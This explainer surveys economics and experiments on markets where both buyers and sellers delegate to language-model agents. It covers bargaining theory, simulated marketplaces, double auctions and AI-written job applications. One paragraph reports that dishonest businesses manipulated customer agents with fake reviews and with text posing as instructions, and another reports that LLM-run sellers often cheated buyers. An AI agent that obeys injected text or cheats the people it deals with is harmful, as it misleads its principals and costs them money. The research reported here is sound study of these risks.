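# Markets where buyers and sellers both delegate to language models

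## What it means for both sides of a market to delegate

People and firms have long let others deal for them in markets. A family selling a house hires an estate agent, a union in a wage dispute hires a lawyer, and a manufacturer employs buyers to haggle with its suppliers. Language models, programs that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, now do some of this work. They write and sort job applications, search shops for products, and negotiate prices. In some markets, buyers and sellers already use separate models to deal with each other, so what each side gets depends partly on which model the other side chose.

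Economists call the person or firm with something at stake the *principal*, and whoever acts for them the *agent*. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what AI may do to markets, uses "principal" for both a consumer who uses an assistant and a business that sets software to deal with its customers. The agents here are AI systems, usually built around a language model, that search, write, screen or bargain for a principal. Much of the older theory, in which the agents are people such as managers and lawyers, also applies to these systems.

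### What there is to divide

If a buyer values a good at 100 and a seller's cost is 60, trading makes them better off by a total of 40. That 40 is the *surplus*, and the price only determines how they split it. At a price of 80, each side gets 20; at 90, the buyer gets 10 and the seller gets 30. The most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept are their *reservation prices*, here 100 and 60. If the buyer could get the same good elsewhere for 85, their reservation price would be 85, even though they still value the good at 100.

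If both sides knew both numbers, a deal would have little reason to fail. Usually each side knows only its own. Facts that matter to a deal but are known to only one side are called *private information*. Because the other side can't see its number, the buyer is tempted to claim it can't pay much, and the seller is tempted to exaggerate its costs. Sometimes both exaggerate so much that a trade worth 40 does not happen.

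Delegation adds another way to miss a deal, because an agent has to estimate what the good is worth. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a market in which both sides delegate and shows that two agents can follow the same fairness rule and still fail to trade. Suppose both agents are told to split the surplus evenly, and both know the seller's cost is 60. The seller's agent estimates from purchase records that the good is worth 100 to the buyer, so it asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates from what its principal told it that the value is 76, so it will pay at most 68. They fail to trade even though both estimates are well above the seller's cost.

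A market settles into an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. If s_i is participant i's choice, s_−i is everyone else's and u_i is i's payoff, then u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s′_i, s_−i) for every participant i and every alternative s′_i. This is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls it "a complete prediction". It predicts what people will do, but they may not like the result.

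### Drafting, filtering and dealing

Buyers and sellers give models very different amounts of authority. They give the least when the model only drafts a cover letter or a counter-offer, and a person edits it and decides whether to send it.

With filtering, the model decides what the person sees. Shahidi and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, wrote a few lines about the tasks they like. One wanted games and puzzles, nothing longer than 30 minutes or below $10 an hour, and no audio recording. From that, a model could rank the available tasks and reasonably guess that the same person would dislike recording video. Filtering gives the model more authority than it appears to, because the person chooses only among the items at the top of the list. The model's decision to leave out the rest is final, and nobody is likely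 to notice if it leaves something out by mistake.

A model with full authority makes and accepts binding offers itself. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) defines such a delegate as a system that holds a principal's preferences and has permission to take consequential actions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace, agents on both sides closed sales without asking their owners.

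The amount of authority people give a model can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed an exchange and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model: an Advisor that suggested a move, a Coach that commented on the player's own idea, and a Delegate that moved by itself. Players could refuse the help on any turn. The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of players and the Delegate of 19%, but group surplus rose significantly only in the games with the Delegate. The model's proposals created more joint surplus than the players' own in all three games, but people kept rewriting or ignoring the proposals from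 the Advisor and the Coach.

That is decent evidence that human review can make results worse, but the game favors the model because each chip has a stated value that the model can read. Someone who overrides an agent about a job or a house may know something they never managed to put into the instructions.

### Why send someone else to bargain

The obvious reasons to use an agent are that it costs less than the principal's own time or does the task better. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that an agent can also be useful because it is unable to give way.

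Schelling's essay on bargaining is about the "distributional" side, where more for one party means less for the other, rather than the "efficiency" side, where the parties look for changes that suit them both. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces a limit of $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe this. So the buyer makes it true with an enforceable bet that costs $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to the buyer. A seller who can see the bet does best to take the $16,000.

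Delegating to an agent can commit a bargainer to a position, as a bet can. Schelling describes two ways this works. In the first, the agent has limited authority. If a board of directors authorises its representative to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the representative cannot offer more, which strengthens the firm's bargaining position. In the second, the agent has interests of its own. A motorist's threat to sue over an accident is weak, but an insurance company's threat is more credible because the other side knows the company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

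The commitment works only if the other side can see it and believes that nobody can undo it. Otherwise the principal gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The seller can also commit. If the parties bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives. If the buyer has committed to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

The instructions given to a language model are easy to write and change, and the other side normally cannot read them. An agent's statement that it may not go above 68 is therefore not credible unless something backs it up. In Xie's model, machines enforce the agents' orders, and verification saves a trade only when it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the seller's agent received evidence of a high value can justify a high price. Proof that the agent follows a restrained pricing rule addresses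 the separate worry that it will take more than its orders allow.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied the idea to firms, where owners write their managers' contracts. When a firm has few competitors, an owner who cares only about profit often does better by not paying the manager for profit alone, because the manager's incentives also change what rivals do.

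An example with two firms shows why. Suppose the market price is 40 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units, the price is 20 and each firm earns 100. Now one owner offers a visible bonus of 7.5 per unit, so the manager acts as if a unit cost only 2.5. The owner can lower the manager's fixed salary by the same total amount, so the bonus costs nothing. That firm makes 15 units, and the rival, expecting this, cuts its output to 7.5. The first firm's profit rises to 112.5 and the rival's falls to 56.25. But the rival's owner can offer a bonus too. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both pay 6 per unit, each firm makes 12 units and the price falls to 16. Each firm then earns 72, less than the 100 it would have earned if both managers had maximised profit.

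When firms compete on price and sell somewhat different goods, the distortion runs the other way, and Fershtman and Judd find that managers receive less than their marginal profit. A manager who is slow to cut prices encourages the rival to keep prices up, so both firms earn more and their customers pay higher prices. In this theory, whether delegation helps the principals depends on how the other side's agent responds.

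### The delegation game

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people (the principals) who delegate to machines (the agents) that then interact with each other. It models this as two games with the same moves, all made by the agents. The payoffs in the first game represent what the agents pursue, and those in the second represent what the principals care about.

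Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both pick the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each scores 3. If they had taken different roads, they would have averaged 4. This is a failure of cooperation. It would be a failure of control if a car took the motorway when its passenger wanted to see the sea. Sourbut and colleagues prove that failures of cooperation alone can make the principals' loss arbitrarily large, even when every agent is perfectly loyal and competent.

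Sourbut and colleagues take the agents as given, but in a market the principals pick them. The *delegation game* that matters for markets therefore has two stages. First each principal chooses and instructs an agent, and then the agents deal with each other.

The good in the earlier example is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. Two ordinary agents agree on a price of 80. A stronger agent costs 3 and moves the price by 8 in its principal's favour. If only the buyer gets one, the price is 72, so the buyer nets 28 − 3 = 25 and the seller gets 12. If both get one, their effects cancel and the price is 80 again. Each cell gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's.

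| | Seller has an ordinary agent | Seller has a stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has an ordinary agent** | 20, 20 | 12, 25 |
| **Buyer has a stronger agent** | 25, 12 | 17, 17 |

The buyer is better off with the stronger agent whether the seller has the ordinary one (25 against 20) or the stronger one (17 against 12), and the same is true for the seller. So both buy it, and each ends up with 17 instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. It arises whenever the shift in price is larger than the fee. Neither side can fix this by going back to the ordinary agent alone, because it would then get 12 instead of 17.

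The example assumes that the agents always reach a deal and that skill only changes the price. In a variant without those assumptions, two ordinary agents agree 70% of the time, an unequal pair 80% and two strong agents 95%, and the fee is due whether or not there is a deal. With two ordinary agents, each side gets 0.70 × 20 = 14 on average. In an unequal pair, the stronger side gets 0.80 × 28 − 3 = 19.4 and the weaker side 0.80 × 12 = 9.6. With two strong agents, each side gets 0.95 × 20 − 3 = 16.

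| | Seller has an ordinary agent | Seller has a stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has an ordinary agent** | 14, 14 | 9.6, 19.4 |
| **Buyer has a stronger agent** | 19.4, 9.6 | 16, 16 |

The equilibrium is the same as before, with both principals buying the stronger agent, but now each gets 16 instead of 14. The 8 affects whether principals buy strong agents, but not whether they are better off once both have them. They are better off only if the agreement rate rises by more than 15 percentage points, since each side's half of the surplus is 20 and the fee is 3. If two strong agents agreed only 80% of the time, both principals would still buy them, and each would get 13. Rapid adoption of better agents is therefore poor evidence that they benefit their principals.

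### Enlarging the surplus or fighting over it

Whether better agents enlarge the surplus or only fight over how it is divided is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between markets. The best-documented case of agents only fighting over the division involves human lawyers. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines 814 pay disputes, mainly involving police officers, that went to arbitration in New Jersey between 1978 and 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Employers won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer, 19% when only the union had one, and 71% when only the employer did. When both sides had lawyers, employers won 45%, which is not a statistically significant difference from the 41% they won when neither did. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978.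 By the end of the period, each side used them in about 90% of cases.

The lawyers were not assigned at random, so some of the gap may reflect which disputes attracted them. Ashenfelter and colleagues also point out that lawyers have little room to increase the total gains when a dispute is over a single number, but could do so when there are several things to bargain over. Even in New Jersey, they found that lawyers may have persuaded employers to make more reasonable offers in the first six years, though this effect later disappeared.

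Early evidence on AI agents is mixed. In the chip game, players who did not use the Delegate gained 21.6% more surplus when others did, because the proposals in circulation were better. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) computed equilibria of a game much like the one above, in which two parties each pick a delegate from a set drawn from 13 language models. The payoffs came from about 80,000 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, adding a new model to the set often helped one party and hurt the other. Because these are benchmark games rather than real transactions, they show that the conflict arises with existing models but not how common it is in real markets.

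A price alone doesn't show whether an agent created value, since a seller who gets 88 instead of 80 may just have taken 8 from the buyer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms, compares the agents' deals with a theoretical equilibrium. The comparison is meant to distinguish agents that create value from those that give it to the other side and those that destroy it by stalling or by accepting terms worse than no deal.

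Both sides already use models in several markets. In hiring, applicants write with them and employers interview with them. In procurement, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents negotiate terms and close deals, while companies work out how much authority to give them. Choudary's *Agents* (2026) describes new consumer assistants that search and compare, and that may in time deal directly with sellers' agents. Dating is further behind, though Shahidi and colleagues list it among the markets that suit agents because there are far more candidates than anyone can look at. People who study these markets have four main views about their future. Some expect easier search and bargaining to make markets more efficient. Others expect signals, such as the effort put into a tailored application, to stop revealing hidden qualities once anyone can produce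 them effortlessly. Some worry that models shared by many firms will spread the same errors across a whole market, and others that people and companies with stronger agents will take from those with weaker ones.

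## The view that agents on both sides make markets more efficient

The optimistic view is that language models can make markets more efficient by lowering *transaction costs*, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, learning prices, agreeing on terms and checking that both sides keep their word. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs do much to explain why firms exist. A company makes a part itself when finding and managing an outside supplier would cost more than the supplier could save it. Shahidi and colleagues, whose survey takes its title from Coase, argue that many transaction costs are the cost of someone's time, and that a language model can do much of the same work for very little money.

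The good in the earlier example has a surplus of 40. If arranging the trade takes the two sides time worth 45 between them, they are better off not trading. If agents cut that to 5, the trade goes ahead and leaves 35 to share. Neither side has to out-bargain the other for this gain, so the argument is strongest for trades that people currently don't bother to make.

### How agents lower each cost

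Search is the simplest case. Someone with a broken sink might phone three plumbers, while an agent can ask fifty for a quote, read all their reviews and keep looking long after a person would have given up. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to hurt firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose plans that don't match how much they call. If agents steer buyers towards better products, firms have more reason to improve what they sell and less reason to spend on persuasion.

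The time saved on communication depends on both sides having agents. Sellers know a lot that they never publish, because no website lists every version of a product, and buyers rarely phone to ask. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magentic Marketplace* that a shopping agent that only browses websites has the same problem as a human shopper. If the seller also has an agent, the buyer's agent can ask it, and no person has to spend time answering.

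In standard theories of bargaining, people settle because they lose something by waiting. An agent uses only computing power to negotiate, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. The more patient side has an advantage. If both sides have equally patient agents, presumably neither has that advantage, and neither agent has much reason to settle soon.

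Contracting is the weakest part of the case. An agent can easily check that a delivery matches the order, and Shahidi and colleagues expect the costs of enforcing agreements and verifying identity to collapse. But agents can pass for people, and one person can use them to run many false identities. Shahidi and colleagues therefore want digital identity systems and verified credentials. Somebody has to build these, and most people have to adopt them, before the savings appear.

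### Trades and markets that become possible

Some trades are too small to be worth a person's time. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the survey, Rothschild suggests that agents could buy small pieces of content for less than a cent each. Millions of these purchases might add up to a real market.

Agents could also make it practical to run markets that need more information than people will supply. Some of the best-understood procedures for matching workers with jobs require everyone to rank all their options, which is impractical when there are a thousand. In the study of Prolific workers, a model that had read a worker's short description ranked a large set of tasks more accurately than workers themselves ranked a smaller set. This suggests that ranking was difficult because it took effort, not because people's tastes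 were complex, at least for short online tasks.

Another of their examples is questions people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry that asking will count against her. If applicants and employers commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question, asking doesn't reveal who cares about the answer.

### Why cheaper search may not bring lower prices

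Economists made a similar prediction about the internet. Many expected it to wipe out price differences between shops, because customers could find the cheapest one in seconds. This mostly did not happen, and Shahidi and colleagues give several reasons why agents might disappoint in the same way.

One reason is *obfuscation*, in which firms respond to better comparison by making their prices harder to compare, for instance with a low headline price and fees that appear later. Agents may detect the current tricks, but firms will then have a reason to invent tricks that work on agents. Another reason is that better search helps people find products that suit their tastes. A buyer who has found exactly the right product is less willing to switch, so its seller can charge more, though the buyer may still be better off.

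Agents may also reveal too much. If the seller learns that the good is worth 100 to the buyer, it can ask for 99. The trade still creates the full surplus of 40, so economists would call it efficient, but the buyer gets only 1. Shahidi and colleagues accept that efficiency doesn't determine who gets the gains, and they expect buyers' agents to hold back information for this reason.

Rothschild also worries about large platforms such as Amazon, which owe part of their power to the difficulty of dealing with many separate sellers. A platform can preserve that difficulty by restricting which agents may talk to each other on its site. Transaction costs would then stay high even though the technology to lower them exists.

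### A simulated market for restaurant orders

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built an artificial market to test how much of this promise existing models could deliver. In the main version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. One set of businesses consisted of Mexican restaurants and another of home-improvement contractors. Each restaurant customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent knew the request and the average price of the dishes, but had to find out which restaurants could meet the request and at what price. It could search, send messages and pay, and the restaurants' agents could answer and propose an order.

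An order's value to the customer was U = V × F − P, where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the dishes, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the dishes cost $20 on average, V is $40, so a complete order at $17 is worth 40 − 17 = $23 to the customer. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the same meal is worth 0 − 17 = −$17. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of these values over all customers. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the experiment, puts the highest possible total for the restaurants at about $2,200, or $22 a customer.

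Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with three simple rules: choose at random among restaurants that serve the right dishes, choose the cheapest of those, or choose at random among restaurants that have both the right dishes and the right amenities. With a realistic search tool, which matched words in menus and returned pages of ten results, the leading commercial models beat the first two rules. When the marketplace gave each agent the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the third rule and came very close to the best possible total. So the agents lost most of the value while searching for suitable restaurants, but were good at asking questions and choosing among a few of them.

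This supports the argument about communication, but the market had no human customers, so nobody knows whether they would have done better or worse than the agents. Rothschild complains that researchers often compare agents with an all-knowing ideal rather than with the people they would replace.

The results on search are less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100, and every model did worse with the longer list. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, fell 44%, while GPT-4.1 fell only from 1,850 to 1,700. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and still fell from 1,700 to 1,350. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable restaurants cluttered the text the model had to track and made the first proposals to arrive more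 likely to be bad.

The agents usually took the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. GPT-4o took the first proposal every time in the restaurant market, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time. This habit does harm when a later offer is better, and when sellers notice it and respond. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, so a restaurant would gain more from answering faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. The habit also weakens the argument that agents search patiently, since waiting for two more proposals would have taken these agents almost no time or effort.

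The researchers also tested whether dishonest businesses could win customers with false claims, such as invented awards and reviews, or with text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but these tactics could lead GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. Businesses would profit from cheating in a market where many customers used agents this easy to manipulate.

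All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well cope better with long lists. Researchers still take bias toward the first proposal seriously. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, measures a model's preferences only after the model has shown that the order of the options doesn't decide its choice. The bigger limitation is that the simulated buyers and sellers didn't learn from experience. Sellers could not discover that speed or confusing prices would help them, so the experiment leaves out the obfuscation that Shahidi and colleagues expect.

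### Twenty-two traders and one price

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) compared language models with humans by repeating a famous experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, with language models in place of people.

The traders used a *continuous double auction*, the system most large financial exchanges use, in which both buyers and sellers name prices. The highest current offer to buy is the standing bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the standing ask. A buyer who bids at least as much as the standing ask buys immediately at the ask. A bid below the ask becomes the new standing bid if it is higher than the old one, and otherwise has no effect. Sellers follow the same rules in reverse.

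Suppose the standing bid is $1.60 and the standing ask is $2.20. A buyer who values the good at $2.75 can pay $2.20 now and gain 55 cents. The buyer can also bid $1.61 and hope that a seller comes down, but then another buyer may bid more, or the round may end with no trade.

The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each group with reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Each trader could trade once a round. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell. At $2.25, seven sellers would sell but only five buyers would buy, so some seller would have to cut the price. The predicted price is therefore $2.00, with six trades. The buyers would then gain 0 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 1.00 + 1.25 = $3.75 and the sellers would gain the same, for a total of $7.50. No trader knew anyone else's reservation price, yet Smith's human traders moved close to the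 predicted price within a few rounds.

In each of Struski and colleagues' markets, one model played all 22 traders for five rounds. A round lasted up to 300 turns, and each turn went to a randomly chosen trader who had not yet traded. The researchers ran each market ten times, and the table gives the averages for the first and fifth rounds. Dispersion is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

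| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Share of surplus realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |
| Smith's human traders | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |

None of the models fully converged. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest, came closest, but its prices in the fifth round still varied about as much as the human traders' prices had in the first. GPT-5.4's results fluctuated, and it realised only 36% of the surplus in the fourth round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of the surplus kept falling for four rounds, from 83% to 58%, then partly recovered.

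The main reason was that agents haggled over cents, usually improving on the standing price by a single cent. GPT-5.4's agents nearly always waited to trade until the gap between bid and ask had closed, and many rounds ended before it did. Gemini's agents traded more readily, accepting a gap of about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 mini's agents made about as many trades as theory predicts but still lost 9% to 21% of the surplus, because the wrong buyers or sellers sometimes traded. For example, if a seller with a cost of $2.50 finds a buyer at $2.75, a seller who could have supplied the good for $1.50 may be left without a buyer.

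Sellers did better than buyers in two of the three markets. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average price was above $2.00 in every round, by 33 cents at first and 13 cents at the end. With Gemini, it was above $2.00 in every round after the first. With GPT-5.4, it was mostly slightly below $2.00, which favoured buyers. Since supply and demand were symmetric and the same model played both sides, the difference must come from how the model behaves in each role. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers made more than 90% of their price cuts in one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of its buyers' bid increases were larger than 25 cents. Those buyers' principals would have paid more as a result, even though the sellers used the same model.

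The shortfall may be partly temporary. Smith's figures come from a single group of people, and Struski and colleagues concede that GPT-5.4 might complete more trades if rounds were longer, but argue that a market that settles slowly wastes surplus in the meantime and produces unreliable prices. The delay seems minor for software that can take 300 turns very quickly. Gemini's decline over four rounds is harder to dismiss. Struski and colleagues told the agents to maximise profit, but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade. A principal who specified this might get better results.

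Other comparisons with people are more favorable to the agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a car mechanic does. Human sellers in earlier experiments charged about 5.2 to 5.8. Most sellers run by language models charged between 2.7 and 4.7, and their customers nearly always ended up with more surplus than human customers had. But much more of the trade went to a single seller, and sellers with selfish instructions, or none, in many cases cheated almost every time. Total efficiency was higher than in the human markets under some rules and collapsed under others. Letting buyers verify what they had received was a reliable help to people but not to agents, which suggests that protections designed for human markets may not work in markets of agents.

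As in the chip game, the agents in the restaurant market and the double auction started with their principals' preferences spelled out. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a house seller mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them. The results from these experiments are therefore decent evidence about markets for groceries or standard parts, but weak evidence about markets for homes or partners.

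### When offers cost almost nothing

Even an agent that understands its principal perfectly can make the market worse for everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues themselves give the example of hiring, where many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Economists use the term *congestion* when more offers arrive than the people on the other side can properly consider. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets run by language models, notes that Alvin Roth, an economist who designs matching markets, counts congestion among the three failures that a marketplace must manage.

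A small example shows why applicants don't limit how many applications they send. Suppose there are 100 applicants and 100 employers, and each employer has time to read five applications. If every applicant sends five, employers read them all. If one applicant sends 50 while the others send five, about 42 of the 50 will be read, so everyone has a reason to send more. Once everyone sends 50, each employer receives 50 and reads five, so each applicant again has an average of five applications read. An applicant who then goes back to sending five will have an average of only 0.5 read. Employers are worse off too. When people could send only five applications, they chose the jobs they wanted most. When everyone sends 50, an employer may spend all of its time on five people who would rather work elsewhere.

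The natural reply is that employers also have agents, which can read all 50 applications. If the agents read them as well as a person would, it helps that applications are easy to send, because each side considers more possible partners. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) finds that each person in its model market needs about five opportunities for 99% of people to find an acceptable partner. Reaching the same 99% with a *stable matching*, in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners, takes about 21 opportunities each. People rarely have time to consider 21 candidates seriously, but agents might.

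The efficiency argument therefore holds only if agents get better at reading messages as fast as writing them gets easier. In the restaurant experiment, every model chose worse from 100 options than from three, which is a bad sign for the argument. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to fall back on fees or limits, such as a charge per post that a person would hardly notice but that would be expensive for an agent sending thousands. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise concludes that markets of agents need designed matching rules, though some of its agents failed to follow the more complicated ones.

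A better reader also can't recover information that the applications don't contain. An applicant who really wanted a particular job could once show it by taking trouble over the letter. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) notes that an employer has no reason to believe "you are my first choice" in a cover letter, since an applicant can write it to every firm. Some job markets have therefore set up official signals that applicants can use to show real interest in particular employers.

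## The view that AI-written applications stop informing employers

The fear that tailored applications will stop informing employers is easiest to understand through Michael Spence's 1973 model, in which education is a *signal*. A signal can reveal a worker's ability in this model because sending it takes time, effort or money.

### Spence's model of signalling

Suppose a strong worker produces 20 for an employer and a weak worker produces 10. Employers can't tell them apart, but they compete for workers, so they pay what they expect a worker to produce. Writing a tailored application doesn't make either worker more productive, but it takes time and effort worth 4 to a strong worker and 12 to a weak one, who has to look up things the strong worker already knows.

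If employers pay 20 to people who send a tailored application and 10 to people who don't, a strong worker gets 20 − 4 = 16 by writing one and 10 without one. A weak worker would get 20 − 12 = 8 by writing one, which is less than 10. So only strong workers write them, and employers are right to pay them more. This is a *separating equilibrium*, in which different types of people send different signals.

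Spence's signal is informative only if able people can produce it more cheaply than others, as Qiu, Yu and Xu note in *Performance Manipulation* (2026). A tool that made applications slightly cheaper for everyone would therefore leave them informative. If sending the signal cost strong workers 1 and weak workers 11, strong workers would net 20 − 1 = 19, and weak workers would still prefer 10 without the signal to 20 − 11 = 9 with it.

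If a language model cuts the cost to 0.5 for everyone, a weak worker could get 19.5 by applying, so all of them apply, and employers can't go on paying 20. If half the workers are strong, the average applicant produces 15. The wage settles at 15 and everyone keeps 14.5, down from 16 for strong workers and up from 10 for weak ones. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which all types send the same signal. Employers can no longer use applications to distinguish strong workers from weak ones, but nobody can stop sending them as long as employers assume that a person who sends none is weak.

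In this example, workers' average income after costs rises from 13 to 14.5, because total output is the same and they spend less on applications. Losing the signal reduces the total only if it puts people in the wrong jobs. Suppose everyone could produce and earn 14 somewhere else. With separation, weak workers go elsewhere and the average is (16 + 14)/2 = 15. With pooling, they take this job for 14.5, although they produce only 10 in it, and the average falls to 14.5. The harm from AI-written applications therefore depends on how informative applications were and how much it matters who gets which job.

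### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short tasks and workers from around the world apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a little over halfway through that period.

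To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals against the job post on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another one by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a person's at least as closely as two people's grades matched each other. They also measured effort, as the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

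In that period, proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. Individual workers wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent more time on them, and workers who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers would pay more for the job-specific part of the score, but not measurably more for general quality.

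By spring 2024 the value of a more tailored proposal had fallen from $26 to $15. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took more time scored lower. Overall, scores varied more than before, but tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well. The time spent on a proposal still predicted this.

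Language models may also have changed what employers outsource and how productive workers are. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a *structural model*, a set of equations for how people make choices, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort is easier for able workers, and the quality of the proposal depends partly on luck. The employer judges ability from the proposal, the price and the worker's record, then hires whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

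The researchers could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from workers' effort and from data on how price and effort affect the chance of being hired. If a worker put in a lot of effort for a small improvement in that chance, effort must have come easily to that worker, so the researchers inferred high ability. By these estimates, employers would pay $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. The information visible to employers on a worker's profile explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

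Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals from the model, leaving only prices and profiles. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly when competing on price alone. Average wages fell by 5% and workers' total surplus by 4%. Employers' surplus rose slightly, by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Total surplus fell by only 1%, so the main effect in this market was to move work from stronger to weaker workers.

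These estimates are for a complete loss of the signal. Employers in 2024 still put some value on tailoring, so the real effect by then was presumably smaller. The estimates also assume that people who can easily write a good proposal are good at the job. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports this, but it was observed only among workers whom employers hired.

### How employers responded

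Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site in the months around April 2023, when it launched the AI writing tool, which wrote a tailored cover letter at the click of a button. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had access, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

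Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations. Access helped most when a worker's earlier letters had been generic, a pattern that makes strong and weak applicants harder to tell apart. Workers rarely improved the AI-written letters, sending more than 75% of them within a minute of clicking the button. Each worker was more likely to get a job when they spent longer editing the letter for it, but perhaps only because people edit more carefully when a job suits them.

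Cui and colleagues then compared 5.8 million applications from before and after the launch. A callback on this site means that the employer opens a private chat with the applicant. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but the drop suggests that employers began to discount tailored letters in general. If so, people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for the work. The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site in the previous three months and by 28% among other employers.

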